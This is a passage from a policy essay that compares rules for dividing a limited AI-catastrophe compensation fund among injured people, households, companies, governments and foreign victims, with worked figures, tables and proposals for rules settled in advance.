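| Individuals first, pro rata among themselves | 1.2 million | 6,000 | 0 |
| The injured in full, then households | 2 million | 2,000 | 0 |
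| Care and lost support, then individuals pro rata | 1.54 million | 4,286 | 0 |

Governments get nothing under any of these. Putting only governments last does little for people, because companies collect nearly two-thirds of the $6.4 billion that governments give up. Paying companies after people as well helps much more, raising an injured person's payment from $436,000 to $1.2 million even if the fund gives injury no priority over other personal losses.

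Companies have two good objections. First, a firm that closes puts people out of work, and those workers may have no claim of their own. Second, "companies" includes both oil majors and family bakeries. The fund can answer the second objection at little cost by treating the first 10,000 dollars of each company's award like a household's. If 300,000 companies claim, that adds 3 billion dollars to the awards that share the last 12 billion, and each household gets 3,871 dollars instead of 4,286.

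Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. This makes the usual argument against paying large companies first, that they can insure themselves or spread the loss over many shareholders, weaker for AI than for fire or flood.

Claimants who rank last may still receive something. If other developers had to add 36 billion under a scheme like Friedman's, the fund could pay individuals their full 40 billion and still give companies and governments 18 per cent. Companies might wait years for this second payment, because that scheme might collect from other firms only after the responsible one has run out of money.

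Of these orders, paying first for care and lost support looks best on balance. It protects the people who would suffer most from a shortfall and still pays households a useful sum. However, officials must divide every injury award into parts. Standard amounts for each type of injury would make this quicker but less exact in some cases.

### An engineered disease

Paying injury claims first would help less if someone used AI to design a disease, because almost every claim would be for an injury. Suppose 50 million people have a mild illness and are owed 1,000 dollars each, and 10,000 have a grave one and are owed 2 million each. If they all share the fund's 24 billion dollars pro rata, people with the mild illness get about 17 billion in total, and each gravely ill person gets about 686,000. How severe an injury must be to get priority would therefore matter more than the distinction between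 injury and property damage.

Illnesses that appear years later make it harder to decide how much to pay the first patients. Suppose experts expect between 5,000 and 15,000 more grave cases over the next twenty years. If the fund pays the first 10,000 people in full and another 10,000 fall ill, each person in the later group gets 400,000 dollars. If the fund reserves enough for the highest forecast, it can initially pay each person only 960,000 dollars, or 48 per cent of the full amount.

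Paying patients yearly would ease this conflict. A patient whose care and lost earnings come to 30,000 dollars a year for forty years could be paid each year instead of receiving 1.2 million at once. The first year for 10,000 patients would cost 300 million, leaving 23.7 billion in the fund while its managers learn how many people are falling ill. Patients would bear the risk that the fund runs short later, so it should keep a reserve for them. Families might fairly complain that the payments stop when a patient dies early.

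Some government spending should also be paid before victims' claims. If spending $1 billion on vaccination prevents 1,000 grave cases, it saves $2 billion in awards. Spain's nuclear law already partly reflects this reasoning by ranking preventive measures ahead of property damage.

In a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, hardly any order of payment would help. Dividing 24 billion dollars among everyone in the United States would give each person about 70 dollars. The fund would do more good by paying for one narrow need, such as the care of orphaned children, and leaving other losses to general government relief.

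### A failure of power or payment systems

If the harm is mostly economic, paying injury and death claims first is an easy decision. Suppose a blackout kills 500 people, and their families are owed 1 billion dollars in total. Twenty million households are owed 500 dollars each, and companies are owed 89 billion. If the fund divides its money pro rata, everyone receives 24 per cent of their claim. If it pays the bereaved families in full first, everyone else receives 23.2 per cent, which is about 4 dollars less for each household.

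The main dispute would be over business losses, which are hard to define. Trout and colleagues put the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about 150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Loss of life accounts for 14 billion and property for 42 billion. Under a pro rata rule, claims for lives would get a quarter of the fund if it covered only lives and property, but about 9 per cent if it also covered lost output. A broad definition of loss can therefore reduce payments to victims' families as much as a low place in the order of payment.

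Lost sales should rank lowest among business claims. A shop that closes for a week may recover some of the lost sales the following week, and customers who cannot buy from one firm often buy from another. Damage to machinery is not offset in this way, and an accountant can value it far more easily.

When payment systems fail, many people need access to money more than they need compensation. A customer whose bank balance disappears from the screen for two weeks still owns the money but may be unable to buy food. The fund could lend 1,000 dollars each to 5 million such households. If 95 per cent repaid, the loans would cost 250 million dollars, compared with 5 billion for grants, and leave nearly all of the 24 billion for later awards.

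### Harm without clear victims

Some AI harm could build up slowly. Tran mentions bias in automated decisions, environmental damage from computing, and a gradual loss of reliable information. The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers a little of this, because it counts deaths from the cumulative operation of a developer's models over any twelve months. But the threshold is 100 deaths, so a developer whose models caused 90 deaths every year would never meet that test.

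If 100 million people each suffered a small part of such a harm, 24 billion dollars would give them 240 dollars each, before the cost of checking claims. Most would have no way to show that AI had harmed them. Spending the money on shared remedies, such as correcting biased records or supporting local news, would probably help them more.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) offers a partial model. It proposes that AI developers commit in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits, and that the spending do good effectively, have accountable managers, seem fair to the public and keep developers willing to join. The last criterion makes sense for a voluntary gift, but a developer that owes damages should have no such influence over how victims' money is spent.

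Shared remedies, such as a public programme against bias, would fail the few people who suffered severe and provable harm. A man who spent a year in prison because of a faulty identification needs compensation. The fund should pay such people first and spend the remaining money on everyone else.

### Victims in several countries

Courts usually base much of the award for a death on the income the person would have earned. Forty years at 50,000 dollars a year comes to 2 million dollars, and forty years at 2,500 dollars a year comes to 100,000. Suppose 5,000 people die in a rich country and 5,000 in a poor one, and the fund has 5 billion dollars for their families.

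| Rule | Each family in the rich country | Each family in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 952,000 | 47,600 |
| First 100,000 of each award, then pro rata | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Same sum for every death | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Paying awards pro rata sends 95 per cent of the money to the rich country. Paying the first 100,000 dollars of each award in full more than doubles what the poorer families get and reduces what the richer ones get by about 5 per cent.

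Paying the same sum for every death goes further, and gives the poorer families five times their award. Defenders of this approach can say that the award was wrong to begin with, since it valued a life by the person's salary. But children in an expensive city cannot live on what would support a family in a poor country. Paying a standard sum for each death, plus compensation for lost support up to a ceiling, would meet both points reasonably well.

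The developer's home country will have the company's assets and the country's own courts within reach, and may put its own people first. Tran warns that sudden, politically sensitive disasters give states strong incentives to act alone or opportunistically. In the case with $150 billion in awards, suppose the home country's people and companies hold a tenth of the total. Paying their $15 billion in full would leave $9 billion for the other $135 billion, so victims abroad would get 6.7 per cent of their awards instead of 16 per cent.

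Whether a government can fairly favor its own citizens depends on where the money comes from. If it adds taxpayers' money to the fund, it may reasonably give that money to them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the developer's insurance or assets, because the developer owes a foreign victim as much as a local one. Any fund should therefore keep the two kinds of money in separate accounts.

Foreign victims also need a court that will hear them. Nuclear treaties generally send claims to the country where the accident happened, but an AI model might be built in one country, run on computers in a second and cause harm in fifty. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply if the model was on sale in a state that had passed it, and as worded, a victim abroad could sue there. Victims who can't afford an American lawyer would benefit only if they could join a class action.

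In some countries, no government will be able to file claims. The UN Compensation Commission relied on governments to file them, and Palestinians without a state to act for them often filed late. Tran describes a better precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up no-fault schemes for people injured by vaccines. These schemes covered conflict zones and states without working courts or insurance markets. An AI fund could likewise take claims directly from individuals and reserve a share of its money for places where a war or a failed government prevents people from filing on time.

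It is less clear who would finance such a scheme. Governments had a good reason to pay for vaccine injuries because vaccines protected the public. Tran points out that private companies develop AI largely for profit, and that if public money compensated its victims, taxpayers could bear the losses while those companies kept the gains. Rivalry between the United States and China would make an agreement even harder to reach.

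### Money for the first weeks

Hospitals and engineers need money before courts award damages, so a fund that waits for the courts will not have it in time. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares ways of deciding when catastrophe bonds should pay. Waiting for court-awarded damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event may not match what counts as a catastrophe. One mixed design moves the money into escrow when the event occurs and releases it once a court confirms liability.

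At least part of the money should be paid out with no condition except that the event has happened, because a hospital can't spend money held in escrow in the first week. The amounts would be small at first. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers could support bonds of 350 to 500 million dollars. 500 million dollars would provide 250 dollars for each of 2 million households, or 50,000 dollars towards treatment for each of the 10,000 injured people. In this case, the injured should be paid first, along with the teams stopping the harm from spreading.

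Paying those teams early conflicts with the rule that puts governments last. The fund can resolve this by paying a government first, up to a limit, for shutting down a dangerous system or restoring power to hospitals, and last for rebuilding offices. If the limit were 5 per cent of the fund, or 1.2 billion dollars, and the fund then followed the order that starts with care and lost support, a household would get 3,857 dollars instead of 4,286. Early repairs would probably save most households more than the 429 dollars they lose.

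### Choices that could come before the disaster

According to RAND, American victim compensation programmes are usually created after a disaster, differ widely and often cause considerable controversy. Countries can settle much of this before an accident, as some do in their nuclear laws. France's environmental code fixes the order of payment, and the government has up to six months after an accident to publish how the money will be shared out. Finland divides money pro rata and lets its financial supervisor set a temporary percentage when a shortfall looks likely. In Britain, Parliament may treat different kinds of claims differently if it adds money after an accident, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports.

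A similar split would suit AI:

| Fix in advance | Decide afterwards |
|---|---|
| Care and lost support come first, with a threshold of severity | How many people meet the threshold |
| Large companies, insurers and most government costs come last | Which repairs count as urgent |
| Nationality does not affect payments from the developer's money | Whether a government adds money for its own citizens |
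| Individuals may file directly | The filing deadline in each country |
| A small emergency payment on a measurable event | The first percentage and the reserve |

People are more likely to agree on the left-hand column before a disaster, when companies and governments can't yet tell how much they would lose by ranking last. A business that knows it will be paid last can also prepare by buying insurance or keeping a generator. Some details would still have to differ by type of harm. Under Trout's plan for government indemnity, an agency would estimate the damage from various disaster scenarios. At little extra cost, it could also publish an example of how the money would be divided in each one.

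The terms of an insurance pool or a catastrophe bond can fix in advance who is paid first, but only for the money they cover. A developer's remaining assets would still be distributed under bankruptcy law, which in the United States only Congress can change. Victims abroad would also need either a treaty or a promise from the developer, written into the pool from the start, to pay them on the same terms as victims at home.
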